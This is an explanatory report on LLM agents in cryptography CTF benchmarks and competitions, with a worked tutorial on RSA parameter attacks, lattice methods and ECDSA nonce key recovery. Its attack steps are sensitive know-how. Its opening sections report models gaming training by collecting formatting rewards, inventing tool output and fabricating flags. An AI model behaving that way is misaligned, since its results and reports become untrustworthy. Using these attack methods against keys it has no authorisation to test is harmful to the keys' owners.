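Training can greatly improve small models on a narrow set of puzzles. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) introduces Random-Crypto, a program that generates puzzles of 50 types with fresh keys and flags. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model about a quarter the size of Qwen3-32B, on 5,000 of these puzzles and used another 50, checked by hand, for testing.

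During training, the model attempted each puzzle eight times, and a program scored every attempt. Training then made the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above the average of the eight. A correct flag earned 1 point, code that ran without errors earned 0.5, and a valid tool request or a properly formatted answer earned a small additional reward. Training used only easy puzzles, because on hard ones the model almost never found the flag and learned to collect just the small rewards for well-formed output.

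After 250 training steps, the model solved 88% of the easy test puzzles in at least one of eight attempts. It is unclear how much it improved, because Muzsai and colleagues give the starting score as 35% in their introduction, but their results imply 10%. The 10% matches the untrained model's score on all 50 test puzzles, including the hard ones, so it may understate the starting score on the easy ones. The trained model was also unreliable, solving only 24% of the puzzles in at least five of the eight attempts.

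Little of this improvement carried over to picoCTF, a set of 120 security puzzles written for people. The model that had reached 88% improved there by one percentage point, to 8%. Versions that had received hints during training reached 18%, up from 10% or less. Most picoCTF puzzles came with files that the agent could not process well, which limited the scores of all the versions.

About 20 of the Random-Crypto puzzle types are classical ciphers or plain encodings, such as Morse code. CipherBank, another 2025 benchmark, uses decryption to study how models reason, and Wang and colleagues note that it covers only classical ciphers. Such ciphers test different skills from the problems in AICrypto. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same amount, so a short program can try all 25 possible keys. Decrypting one without a program shows whether a model can apply a rule accurately, letter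 by letter, whereas finding a mistake in an RSA program depends on algebra and working code.

### Finding the cipher in a compiled program

In most CTF cryptography challenges, the solver can read the source code. Commercial software and malware usually come only as compiled machine code, so an analyst has to reconstruct what the code does. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this task with 432 small programs. Each program encrypts whatever the user types and compares the result with a stored ciphertext. To find the matching input, the agent has to identify the cipher, recover the key from the program and decrypt the stored ciphertext.

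The programs combine 48 ciphers with three ways of mishandling a key and three levels of difficulty. The key is fixed in the program, split into pieces, or generated from a fixed seed. At the first level, the compiler leaves the program's structure mostly intact. At the second, it optimises the code heavily, which makes it harder to follow. The third level also disguises the constants that identify a cipher, such as the fixed substitution table in AES. A conventional search tool recognised 20 of the 48 ciphers before the constants were disguised and only one afterwards.

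Each challenge is worth 100 points, with 25 each for naming the cipher, extracting the key, rewriting the encryption in Python and finding the flag. GPT-5.4 did best of eight models, with an average of 64 points, and found the flag in 59% of challenges. It had three attempts of up to 30 rounds each. A team of three human experts scored 92 points on the 48 programs they were given, all at the hardest level. GPT-5.4's average includes the two easier levels, so the experts' lead on the same programs was probably larger than 28 points. The experts also had more freedom, with up to two hours per program and internet access.

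When the models could not identify a cipher, they tended to name a famous one. GPT-5.4-mini gave AES as a wrong answer 306 times. In failed runs, the models also spent long stretches stepping through the program with a debugger, whereas in successful runs they used it briefly to confirm a specific guess.

The software around the model made more difference in an experiment by Chen and colleagues than in Voet's. They gave GPT-5.4 one attempt at each of 48 especially hard challenges under each of three agent frameworks. It found 19 flags with OpenAI's Codex, 13 with the team's own simple agent, and 8 with D-CIPHER, a system of several cooperating agents built for CTFs. Voet changed only the order of planning and acting, while these frameworks also differ in their tools. A benchmark score therefore depends on the software as well as the model.

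### Memorised solutions, hints and refusals

Players publish write-ups after a competition, and models may have read them in training. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the 85 AICrypto challenges that have an official solution online with the 65 that don't. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the challenges with official solutions and 68% of those without, and the other models also did better on those without. The team concluded that memorised solutions had not meaningfully raised the scores. The evidence for this is reasonable but not conclusive, because the challenges with official solutions may be harder, and players may have posted their own solutions to the rest.

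Taneva found more direct signs of leakage. When Gemini 3 Pro received the Greek-letter puzzle, it searched the internet and found a published write-up. Qwen3-32B had no internet access, but when it ran out of time it invented flags, some of which closely resembled real flags from past competitions. Cutting off internet access therefore prevents only the first kind of leakage.

Models can't have memorized write-ups for a competition that is still running, because there are none yet. *CTFusion* (2026) reports tests of three older models on live competitions, across all kinds of security puzzles. The models did much worse than on NYU CTF Bench, a fixed set of puzzles from 2017 to 2023, where the best of them, GPT-4.1, averaged 17%. Fixed sets may exaggerate what models can do, although part of the drop could come from harder puzzles in the live competitions. The three models ranked in the same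 order on both, so fixed sets may still be useful for comparing models.

Newer agents have done well on new puzzles. At a live San Francisco competition in 2026, Include Security saw agents solve nearly every challenge before the organisers had published any solutions, so the agents can't have memorised those solutions. However, the firm notes that easier challenges are often small variations on older ones.

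Puzzles can also reveal too much. Random-Crypto places each ciphertext in a short story written by a language model. The model's prompt includes the name of the cipher and sometimes the weakness, so the story can reveal both. Even without such clues, the solver knows that a weakness exists and can be found in reasonable time.

Refusals, by contrast, lower scores. Muzsai and colleagues found that OpenAI's content moderation cut short many of o3's attempts. GPT-5.4 refused only 9 of 1,041 attempts in CREBench, but Fluri and colleagues report that safeguards kept two newer models out of CryptanalysisBench. A low score may therefore reflect a company's safeguards more than its model's ability.

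### How agents changed the competitions

By early 2026, agents had largely solved the easier kind of CTF. BSidesSF is a long-running San Francisco competition with easy to medium challenges. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving everything. In 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge, and at least 25 teams solved each one. The top ten teams had automated the whole process, and agents solved most challenges within minutes of their release. According to Include Security, the challenges had not become much easier.

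The firm's own player ran Claude Opus 4.6 on a $100-a-month subscription, with a one-line instruction to solve the challenge and keep track of progress. This setup solved almost everything but did not reach the top ten, because speed decides ties. The winners ran several models at once on each challenge. A small, fast model dealt with the easiest ones, a slower model reasoned about the hardest, and a coordinating model passed useful discoveries between them. The player came fifth alone in 2025 and estimated that the same unaided performance would have come about 75th in 2026.

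When 16 teams solve every challenge in a competition, its results can no longer distinguish strong agents by what they solve, only by speed and cost. The results also can't serve as a human baseline like the one in AICrypto, because the people at the top of the scoreboard are now running agents.

Models succeeded later at harder competitions. At DEF CON in August 2025, players solved two challenges with major help from models, which were of little use on the rest. By December, agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another difficult competition, without help. Members of a leading team told Include Security that challenges involving attacks on symmetric ciphers were harder for models than most categories, because fewer write-ups exist.

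*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (July 2026) classes these topics as settled: standard RSA weaknesses, basic AES mistakes and padding-oracle attacks, which learn a message from a server's error responses. The problems that still resisted include advanced lattice problems and isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. What models can solve depends heavily on the time available. Given far longer than most benchmarks allow, Claude models broke SIKE, which is built on isogenies, and the smallest version of the lattice scheme HAWK.

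### From puzzles to professional work

A high CTF score is good evidence that an agent can turn a known weakness into a working attack when the relevant code is short and the result is easy to check. An audit requires other skills as well. Include Security, which does audits for clients, points out that a typical cryptography puzzle is about 200 lines long, while a client's system may have millions, some of which the tester can't see or run. The tester doesn't know how many flaws there are and has to explain to the client how serious each one is. Straying outside the agreed systems can also do real damage in an audit, whereas in a CTF it might lead to disqualification.

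False positives are the largest gap in what CTFs measure. Submitting a wrong flag usually carries little penalty, and every puzzle contains a real weakness, so a solver never has to conclude that the code is sound. Suppose an agent detects 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound functions. In a library with 1,000 functions, ten of them flawed, it would report nine real flaws and about 50 false ones. A set of puzzles would measure only the detection rate.

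Some audit tasks can be made more like a CTF. Include Security observes that many successful searches for real vulnerabilities with language models did this by limiting the model to a small piece of code and using previously published flaws to describe what a weakness there might look like.

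## Breaking badly chosen RSA keys with algebra and lattice tools

RSA keys suit a narrow search guided by published flaws. A public key is only two numbers, the modulus n and the public exponent e, and cryptographers have spent nearly fifty years cataloguing ways to choose or use them badly. Most of the catalogued attacks exploit a parameter flaw. Two large random primes, an ordinary exponent and random padding defeat them all, so these attacks are not evidence against RSA itself.

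### The order of the checks

A solver usually starts with the quickest checks and tries more complex mathematics only if they fail. In the table, p and q are the primes whose product is n, d is the private exponent, m is the message and c is the ciphertext.

| Check | The secret is exposed if | What the solver computes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | n has about 512 bits or fewer | The factors of n, with a general factoring program |
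| Shared modulus | Someone encrypts one message under the same n with exponents e₁ and e₂ that have no common factor | a and b with a·e₁ + b·e₂ = 1, then m = c₁ᵃ · c₂ᵇ mod n |
| Shared prime | Two moduli have one prime in common | p = gcd(n₁, n₂), the greatest common divisor |
| Close primes | p and q differ by not much more than n^(1/4) | A number a for which a² − n is a square b², then a − b and a + b |
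| Small public exponent | mᵉ is smaller than n | The ordinary e-th root of c |
| Small private exponent | d is below n^(1/4) / 3 | d, from the continued fraction of e/n |
| Partly known secret | The unknown part of p is below n^(1/4), or the unknown part of m is below n^(1/e) | The missing part, by lattice reduction |

Counting the digits of an RSA number shows its size. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a factoring program for graphics processors (GPUs), needed about 700 GPU-hours for the 512-bit number RSA-155. It factors the 100-digit RSA-100 in under a minute on one data-centre GPU. Both numbers come from a list of challenges that RSA Laboratories began publishing in 1991. *New RSA number factored* explains that the names on the list are confusing because some are based on the number of decimal digits and others on the number of bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits, or 862 bits, so it is larger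 than RSA-768, which has 768 bits.

### A shared modulus, worked through

Suppose someone encrypts the same message twice with n = 3233, once with exponent 7 and once with exponent 17. The ciphertexts are 1317 and 2790. Euclid's algorithm, run on the two exponents, gives 5 · 7 − 2 · 17 = 1. The first ciphertext is m⁷ and the second is m¹⁷, so

1317⁵ · 2790⁻² = m³⁵ · m⁻³⁴ = m (mod 3233).

The first factor, 1317⁵ mod 3233, is 2000. The second factor is the inverse of 2790² mod 3233, because the exponent is negative. Since 2790² mod 3233 is 2269, and 2269 · 2740 = 6,217,060 is one more than 1,923 · 3,233, the inverse is 2740. Multiplying the two factors gives 2000 · 2740 = 5,480,000, which leaves a remainder of 65 modulo 3233, so the solver recovers the message, 65, without factoring n.

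One of the AICrypto puzzles of Wang and colleagues encrypts the same message twice with the same modulus n, a product of two 512-bit primes, using exponents 71 and 101 to give ciphertexts c₁ and c₂. Since 37 · 71 − 26 · 101 = 1, the message is c₁³⁷ · c₂⁻²⁶ mod n. The numbers have about 300 digits each, but a Python script for the attack takes a few lines. Random padding would prevent the attack because the two padded messages would differ.

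If a company gives all its staff the same modulus n with different exponents, any employee can use their own e and d to factor n and then work out everyone else's private key. This works even if nobody sends a message twice.

### Primes that are shared or too close

Two RSA moduli that are each hard to factor alone can be easy to factor together if they share a prime. For example, Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of 3233 and 3763 in three divisions: 3763 = 3233 + 530, 3233 = 6 · 530 + 53, and 530 = 10 · 53. The divisor is 53, so 3233 = 53 · 61 and 3763 = 53 · 71. On 617-digit moduli, the algorithm takes a fraction of a second.

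Fermat's method factors n = pq when the primes p and q are close to each other. The solver starts with the first whole number a above the square root of n and increases it until a² − n is a square, b². Then n = a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), which gives the factors. For n = 3233, the first candidate is 57, and 57² − 3233 = 16 = 4², so the factors are 57 − 4 = 53 and 57 + 4 = 61. The number of candidates is roughly (p − q)² / (8√n). This estimate is under one here but more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a typical 2,048-bit key with random primes.

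### Exponents that are too small

A small public exponent e is safe with proper padding. Without padding, a short message raised to the power e may stay smaller than the modulus n. With n = 187 and e = 3, the message 5 becomes 125, and anyone can take the ordinary cube root. Sending the same unpadded message m to three people who all use e = 3 is also unsafe, because the Chinese remainder theorem, a standard way to combine remainders, turns the three ciphertexts into m³, which also has an ordinary cube root.

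Programmers sometimes choose a small private exponent d to make decryption faster, but Michael Wiener showed in 1990 how to recover it. It is related to the public exponent e by e·d = 1 + k·(p − 1)(q − 1) for some whole number k. Since (p − 1)(q − 1) is nearly n, the fraction e/n is very close to k/d. If d is small enough, k/d must be one of the fractions in the continued fraction of e/n, a short list of best approximations that Euclid's algorithm produces.

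For an RSA key with n = 243,361 and e = 138,487, dividing n by e, and then each divisor by its remainder, gives 1, 1 and 3 as the first three quotients. These lead to the fractions 1/1, 1/2 and 4/7. Guessing k = 4 and d = 7 from the last fraction gives (p − 1)(q − 1) = (7 · 138,487 − 1) / 4 = 242,352. Then p + q = n + 1 − 242,352 = 1,010, so p and q are 397 and 613, the two numbers with that sum and the product 243,361.

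A solver can often spot this flaw from the public exponent. Most real keys use 65,537, so an exponent about as long as n suggests that someone picked d first. Dan Boneh and Glenn Durfee later used lattices to raise the limit on d from about n^0.25 to n^0.292.

### Short vectors in a grid

A lattice is the set of points that one can reach by adding whole-number multiples of a few fixed vectors, which form its basis. The same lattice has many bases, and lattice reduction replaces one made of long vectors with one made of short vectors. In two dimensions this works much like Euclid's algorithm. Start with (16, 27) and (9, 16), and keep subtracting from one vector the multiple of the other that shortens it most:

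- (16, 27) − 2 · (9, 16) = (−2, −5)
- (9, 16) + 3 · (−2, −5) = (3, 1)
- (−2, −5) + (3, 1) = (1, −4)

Subtracting a multiple of (3, 1) from (1, −4), or the reverse, no longer gives a shorter vector, so the process stops. The new vectors have lengths of about 3.2 and 4.1, compared with 31.4 and 18.4 at the start, but they generate the same points. The parallelogram they span also has the same area as the original one, since 16 · 16 − 27 · 9 = 13 and 3 · 4 + 1 · 1 = 13. This area, or volume in higher dimensions, is the lattice's determinant, and we can use it to estimate how short a vector the lattice is likely to contain.

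In two dimensions the process always finds the shortest vector. In hundreds of dimensions nobody knows a fast way to do that, which is why designers of post-quantum algorithms use lattices. In 1982 Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published an algorithm, now known as LLL, that runs in polynomial time and finds a fairly short vector. The first vector it returns is at most 2^((w−1)/2) times as long as the shortest one, where w is the number of dimensions. Its length is also at most 2^((w−1)/4) · D^(1/w), where D is the determinant of the lattice. In practice LLL usually does much better than either guarantee.

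### From a partly known prime to a short vector

Don Coppersmith found in 1996 that LLL can recover the rest of a secret that an attacker partly knows. His method takes an equation that holds modulo some number and has a small unknown, and replaces it with one that holds in ordinary arithmetic, where it is easy to solve. The version below follows a later simplification by Nick Howgrave-Graham.

Suppose n = 110,107,021 and a leak reveals all but the last digit of one prime, so that p = 10,000 + x with x between 0 and 9. Three expressions are certain to be multiples of p when x has its correct value:

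- n
- x + 10,000
- x · (x + 10,000)

If we multiply these by whole numbers and add the results, the sum is also a multiple of p. The aim is to find a sum whose coefficients are so small that its value must be below p. The solver writes the three expressions as the rows of a matrix, with one column each for the constant, x and x². A coefficient of x² matters more than a constant, because x can be as large as 10, so the solver multiplies the second column by 10 and the third by 100:

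| Expression | Constant | x, times 10 | x², times 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 110,107,021 | 0 | 0 |
| x + 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0 |
| x · (x + 10,000) | 0 | 100,000 | 100 |

LLL treats the rows as a lattice basis and finds the short vector (210, −1070, 1100). Undoing the scaling gives 11x² − 107x + 210, which is 11 times the third expression, minus 110,107 times the second, plus 10 times the first.

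For every x from 0 to 9, this polynomial has an absolute value below 2,100. At the correct x it is a multiple of p, which is at least 10,000, so it must equal zero. This means 11x² − 107x + 210 = 0 in ordinary arithmetic. The quadratic formula gives x = 7 or x = 30/11, and only 7 is a whole number. So p = 10,007, and dividing n by p gives 11,003.

Trying ten digits would have been quicker here, but the method also works when the missing part is far too long to guess. With these three rows, the determinant is n·X³, where X is the limit on the unknown, so LLL finds a vector of length around n^(1/3) · X. This length must be below p, which is about n^(1/2), so X can be at most about n^(1/6), or 341 bits of a 1,024-bit prime. Coppersmith's full method adds rows made from powers of the same expressions, which raises the limit on X to nearly n^(1/4), or 512 bits, so knowing half of one prime is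 enough to factor n.

An attacker can use the same idea to recover the rest of a message when most of it is fixed text. If c = (known text + x)ᵉ mod n, the attacker can find the unknown part x as long as it is below n^(1/e). With e = 3, the attacker needs to know two thirds of the message. Lattice reduction can also recover ECDSA keys from partly known nonces.

### What the agent does and what SageMath does

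SageMath includes LLL and a function, small_roots, that builds the matrix for Coppersmith's method. The agent has to recognise the problem, express it as a polynomial, choose the bounds and test the result.

Imagine a puzzle whose script prints a 2,048-bit n and the top 600 bits of p. The agent's work would run as follows:

1. It reads the script and notes what is known. The prime has 1,024 bits, so 424 are missing.
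2. It compares this with the conditions. Because 424 is below 512, Coppersmith's method should apply, and there is no reason to try Fermat or Wiener first.
3. It writes the polynomial x + a, where a is the known part of p followed by zeros.
4. It sets the limits. SageMath needs to know that the root holds modulo a factor of n, how large that factor is and how large x may be.
5. It runs the function, adds the root to a and checks that the result divides n.

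The fourth step is easy to get wrong. The beta setting describes the size of the factor, and its default value of 1 makes the function look for a root modulo n instead of p. If the agent sets beta to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the function looks only for roots of up to about 383 bits. It then returns an empty list, although a 424-bit root can be found in theory. Lowering another setting, epsilon, makes SageMath build a larger lattice that can reach the root, but the run takes longer. With beta at 0.49 and epsilon at 0.03, the limit rises to about 429 bits.

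An empty list therefore has at least two possible explanations: the attack doesn't suit the key, or the settings are too strict. An agent that assumes the first too quickly may abandon the right method. To check the script, the agent can generate a fresh key with the same sizes, leak the same number of bits and see whether the script recovers the known secret.

A solver who builds the matrix by hand can also get the scaling wrong. Without the factors of 10 and 100 in the small example, LLL would give the same weight to a coefficient of 400 in every column. In the x² column, that coefficient could add 40,000 to the value, well above p, and the argument that the value must be zero would fail.

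A wrong final answer is easy to detect. The solver can check whether a proposed prime divides n, or re-encrypt a proposed message and compare the result with the ciphertext. The difficult part is finding the right attack and making it run.

### How often models get it wrong

The clearest measurement of how much tools help comes from Muzsai and colleagues, who tested models on 50 generated puzzles with and without Python. Given eight attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 32% without Python and 92% with it, while GPT-4.1 rose only from 26% to 34%. Python may not explain all of the improvement, because the models could also write twice as much text when they had it, and the shorter limit had cut off many of o3's answers. Many of the puzzles were also simple ciphers, not RSA or lattice problems.

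Small models often failed to benefit from the Python tool. At the start of training, Llama-3.1-8B would write a correct script and, in the same reply, invent the output instead of waiting for the script to run. The invented answer ended the attempt, even when the script would have found the flag. Hints sometimes made results worse. They lowered the score of Llama-3.1-70B with Python from 18% to 12%, and Muzsai and colleagues report that smaller models responded to hints with brute-force searches that used up the machine's memory.

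On AICrypto's competition puzzles, models often had trouble choosing the attack, as in the RSA challenge built around ROT13. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the models were poor at accurate numerical analysis, which is needed to set a bound.

These studies mostly record whether the agent found the flag, so they do not separately report how often it got the bounds, the scaling or the choice of attack wrong. Their results are also dated, since Claude's attack on HAWK in July 2026 involved much harder lattice mathematics than any of these puzzles.

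### Real keys with bad parameters

Shared primes turned out to be common on the internet. In *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (2012), Nadia Heninger, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues collected public keys from millions of servers and devices that used TLS or SSH, a protocol for remote login. They had more than 11 million different RSA moduli, which make some 60 trillion pairs, too many to test one at a time. So they used a faster method:

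1. Multiply all the moduli together to get one enormous number P.
2. For each modulus n, compute the remainder of P divided by n², and divide that remainder by n.
3. Take the greatest common divisor of the result and n. If it is above 1, n shares a prime with another modulus in the collection.

Arranging the multiplications and divisions in a tree reduces the work to a few hours. The team obtained the private keys of 0.5% of the TLS hosts, about 64,000 machines, and of 0.03% of the SSH hosts. Most of these hosts were routers, firewalls and similar devices that had generated their keys with too little randomness. This parameter flaw starts with a software fault, and a device with a good random number generator can use the same algorithm safely.

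In 2022 the security researcher Hanno Böck used Fermat's method to break RSA keys from printers whose software library had picked the second prime close to the first.

The ROCA flaw, which Matúš Nemec, Marek Sýs and colleagues published in 2017, affected chips made by Infineon for identity cards, laptops and security tokens. To generate keys quickly, Infineon's library built every prime in the form

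p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is the product of the first several primes and k and a are random. For 2,048-bit keys, M is the product of the first 126 primes.

A small M shows the flaw. If M = 2 · 3 · 5 · 7 = 210, an ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by M, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. When M is the product of 126 primes, the powers leave only a minute fraction of the possible remainders. The public modulus is the product of two primes generated this way, so its remainder also matches that of a power of 65537, and anyone can use this to recognise an affected key almost instantly.

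The attacker guesses a, which fixes the remainder of p, and uses Coppersmith's method to find the rest. Knowing a remainder is as useful as knowing some of the digits if the divisor is larger than about n^(1/4). Infineon's M was much larger than that, so the researchers could replace it with a smaller divisor of M, which left far fewer guesses. They estimated that the attack would take 97 processor-days for a 1,024-bit key and about 140 processor-years for a 2,048-bit key in the worst case, and an attacker can divide this work among many machines. Estonia had to replace the certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. Infineon fixed the flaw by correcting its library, without any change to RSA.

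Primes with too many zeros are a more recent example. Backlist's *Biased RSA keys factored via polynomial factorization* (2026) reports that such primes exposed hundreds of real keys, which researchers linked to an already patched bug in the file-transfer program CompleteFTP. A decimal example shows why the zeros help an attacker. The primes 10,103 and 20,201 have the product 204,090,703. Reading it in pairs of digits gives 2, 04, 09, 07, 03, which are the coefficients of 2x⁴ + 4x³ + 9x² + 7x + 3. A computer can easily factor this polynomial into (x² + x + 3)(2x² + 2x + 1), and setting x = 100 gives back the two primes. This works because the digits are too small to carry from one pair into the next.

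Blake (2026) gives a fast method for another special case, in which one prime is close to c·(a/b)ᵏ for whole numbers a, b, c and k. The method depends on that unusual form, so it does not threaten ordinary keys with two random primes of equal size.

### Factoring a key with no flaw

If every check fails, the solver has to use a general factoring method. The best ones for large numbers extend Fermat's idea by looking for two squares that leave the same remainder mod n, which they build by multiplying smaller pieces together. For n = 2701, 52² leaves the remainder 3 and 53² leaves 108. Neither remainder is a square, but 3 · 108 = 324 = 18². The product 52 · 53 leaves 55, so 55² and 18² leave the same remainder. The factors are then 55 − 18 = 37 and 55 + 18 = 73.

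The general number field sieve does this on a much larger scale. A sieving stage collects relations, the equivalents of the two squares above, whose remainders have only small prime factors. A second stage solves a large system of linear equations to find which relations to multiply together. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that factoring the 829-bit RSA-250 took about 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 core-years for solving the equations.

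That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, factored the 862-bit RSA-260. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language article by kjfriedo, summarises Lu's technical account. Lu used the number field sieve in the open-source program CADO-NFS and moved the heavy stages to GPUs. The sieve produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and the final matrix had about 656 million rows. The computation used about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, and the main run took about two weeks.

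Scientific American initially reported that Lu had seemingly not used AI. Lu later said that Devin agents played a substantial part in the engineering, helping to write and optimise the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the computation. Lu estimates that the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold compared with the best publicly known work, but there was no new mathematical attack.

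Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* the factors of the 270-digit, 896-bit number of the same name, found "with Claude". The post prints both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. The primes end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored RSA-896 on otherwise idle GPUs. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The software was again CADO-NFS, and Claude also managed low-priority jobs on up to 2,048 GPUs, according to a Japanese summary, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026). According to the same summary, Weis said the work did not make the number field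 sieve meaningfully faster.

The costs of the two runs support that. A standard estimate of the sieve's work is

exp(1.92 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

which makes RSA-896 about 2.6 times as hard as RSA-260. Lu's run took 13.4 GPU-years, so the estimate for RSA-896 is about 35, close to the actual 30. The GPUs may not have been identical, but there is no sign of an improvement in the algorithm. Both results are advances in the practice of factoring, and neither number had a parameter flaw other than its size.

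By the same estimate, a 1,024-bit key is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896. That would take about 900 GPU-years, or a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs, if the final matrix stays manageable. A company with a large data centre could do this. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous monitoring page, estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 35 billion times the work of RSA-896, which comes to roughly a trillion GPU-years.

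### Google DeepMind's work on 1,024-bit keys

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, reduced the effort needed to forge signatures and factor keys in 1,024-bit RSA. Kovacs (2026), who reports the work in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, adds that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold saving in computation and says that a single forgery takes four billion queries. A device that answered 1,000 queries a second would need about 46 days to answer that many.

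An attacker can forge an unpadded RSA signature without the private key, because the product of two signatures is a valid signature on the product of their messages. With the modulus 187 and private exponent 23, the signature on 2 is 162 and the signature on 3 is 181. Their product mod 187 is 150, which is a valid signature on 6, although the signer never signed 6. Padding is meant to prevent this by making useful products hard to find, but an attacker who can obtain enough signatures may still find some if the modulus is short.

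TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) describes a forgery technique that is practical against 1,024-bit keys, which standards already discourage. The technique also lowers the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses. Some systems that sign on request therefore get less than the full protection of these longer keys, even though nobody can factor them.

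DeepMind's factoring result, like the two records, is an advance in factoring. The forgery result is an advance in attacks on RSA signatures, because it doesn't factor the modulus. For anyone still using a 1,024-bit key, the key's length is a parameter flaw in both cases, and the remedy is a longer key.

At the end of November a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) traces it to a post by Scott Aaronson, who was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had important unpublished results in codebreaking. Elon Musk and others amplified the post, and it turned into a claim about factoring. Anthropic then released a paper on lattices that left RSA intact, as Ferreira (2026) explains in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*.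 Days later the two companies confirmed a weakness that reportedly concerns elliptic curves. No published result gives a practical way to factor a well-chosen 2,048-bit RSA key.

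## Recovering keys from repeated or biased nonces

A mistake with the nonces in ECDSA signatures can reveal the private key even if the key was well chosen, whereas a badly chosen RSA key is weak from the start. In encryption, a repeated nonce exposes messages and can allow forgeries, but does not reveal the key.

### Two signatures with the same nonce

An ECDSA signer computes

s = k⁻¹ · (h + r·d) mod q,

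where, as before, h is the hash, d the private key, k the nonce and r a number from the horizontal coordinate of kG. The modulus, n in the earlier example, is now q. Anyone who has the message and its signature knows h, r and s, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d. A second signature normally adds another equation and another unknown nonce. If the signer reuses k, there are two equations for the same two unknowns.

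Multiplying each equation by k gives s₁·k = h₁ + r·d and s₂·k = h₂ + r·d. The value of r is the same in both because it depends only on k. Subtracting one equation from the other removes r·d, so

k = (h₂ − h₁) / (s₂ − s₁) mod q, and then d = (s₁·k − h₁) / r mod q.

Take q = 101 and r = 20, with hashes 5 and 60 and signatures 16 and 87. (Here r is simply assumed, not computed from a curve, and a real q has about 256 bits.) Then k = 55/71. The inverse of 71 is 37, because 71 · 37 = 2,627 = 26 · 101 + 1, so k = 55 · 37 = 2,035, which is 15 mod 101. Next, d = (16 · 15 − 5)/20 = 235/20. Since 235 is 33 mod 101 and the inverse of 20 is 96, d = 33 · 96 = 3,168, which is 37. (The inverse of 71 is also 37, but that is a coincidence.)

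The points kG and −kG have the same horizontal coordinate, so q − s is as valid a signature as s, and Bitcoin software publishes whichever is smaller. In the example, it would publish 14 instead of 87, and the formula would then give the wrong values k = 23 and d = 3. A careful script therefore tries both s and q − s and keeps the d for which dG equals the public key.

In 2010 the hacker group fail0verflow showed that Sony had signed PlayStation 3 software with the same nonce every time, which revealed the signing key.

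ECDSA is modelled on DSA, an older standard that computes r from powers of a number modulo a large prime. Both use the same signing equation, so the same algebra breaks DSA. *DSA Nonce Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents an interactive tool that runs this attack and can convert the recovered key into a CTF flag. The tool also handles nonces with a known linear relation, k₂ = a·k₁ + b, such as when a programmer adds 1 to the nonce each time. The r values then differ, but two signatures still give two equations for two unknowns, k₁ and d.

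### Biased nonces and the hidden number problem

A signer who never repeats a nonce can still leak the key by choosing nonces that are slightly too small. Rearranging the signing equation gives

t·d + b = k (mod q), with t = r/s and b = h/s.

The attacker knows t and b, and knows that the nonce k is below some limit. Finding the private key d from many such relations is the hidden number problem, which Dan Boneh and Ramarathnam Venkatesan named.

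Suppose q = 101 and every nonce is between 1 and 9. One signature gives 2d + 33 = k₁ and another gives 7d + 47 = k₂, both mod 101. Only nine values of d satisfy the first equation, 35 to 38 and 85 to 89. Of these, only 37 also satisfies the second, with k₁ = 6 and k₂ = 3.

A 256-bit key has too many candidates to list, so the attacker uses lattice reduction, as in the attack on partly known RSA primes. In the example, 37 · (2, 7) + (33, 47) = (107, 306), and subtracting 101 and 303, which are multiples of q, leaves the two nonces, (6, 3). With real keys and enough signatures, the list of nonces is an unusually short vector in the lattice built from the corresponding rows and multiples of q. An extra column records the first row's multiplier, which is d, so the attacker can read d from that vector.

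If the attacker knows *b* bits of each nonce, each signature narrows down d by about *b* bits, so the attacker needs at least the bit length of q divided by *b* signatures. Kudelski Security's *Lattice-free half-half attack on Bitcoin and Ethereum* (2023) cites a 75% success rate from two signatures when the nonces are 128 bits long, half their proper length.

In *Biased Nonce Sense*, Breitner and Heninger searched public blockchains and internet scans for weak signatures. They computed hundreds of Bitcoin private keys and dozens from Ethereum, Ripple, SSH and HTTPS. The 300 or so Bitcoin keys had a total balance of about $54, according to Breitner's *Nonce sense paper online* (2019).

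### Nine missing bits in PuTTY

PuTTY, a popular SSH client, had a much smaller bias. Its developers distrusted random number generators, so in 2001 they began computing each DSA nonce by hashing the private key and the message with SHA-512, then reducing the 512-bit result modulo a number close to q. For DSA, where q had 160 bits, this gave nearly uniform nonces.

In 2014 the developers added ECDSA and reused the code. One of the new curves, P-521, has a 521-bit q. A 512-bit hash is always smaller than q, so reducing it modulo q left it unchanged, and the top nine bits of every nonce were zero.

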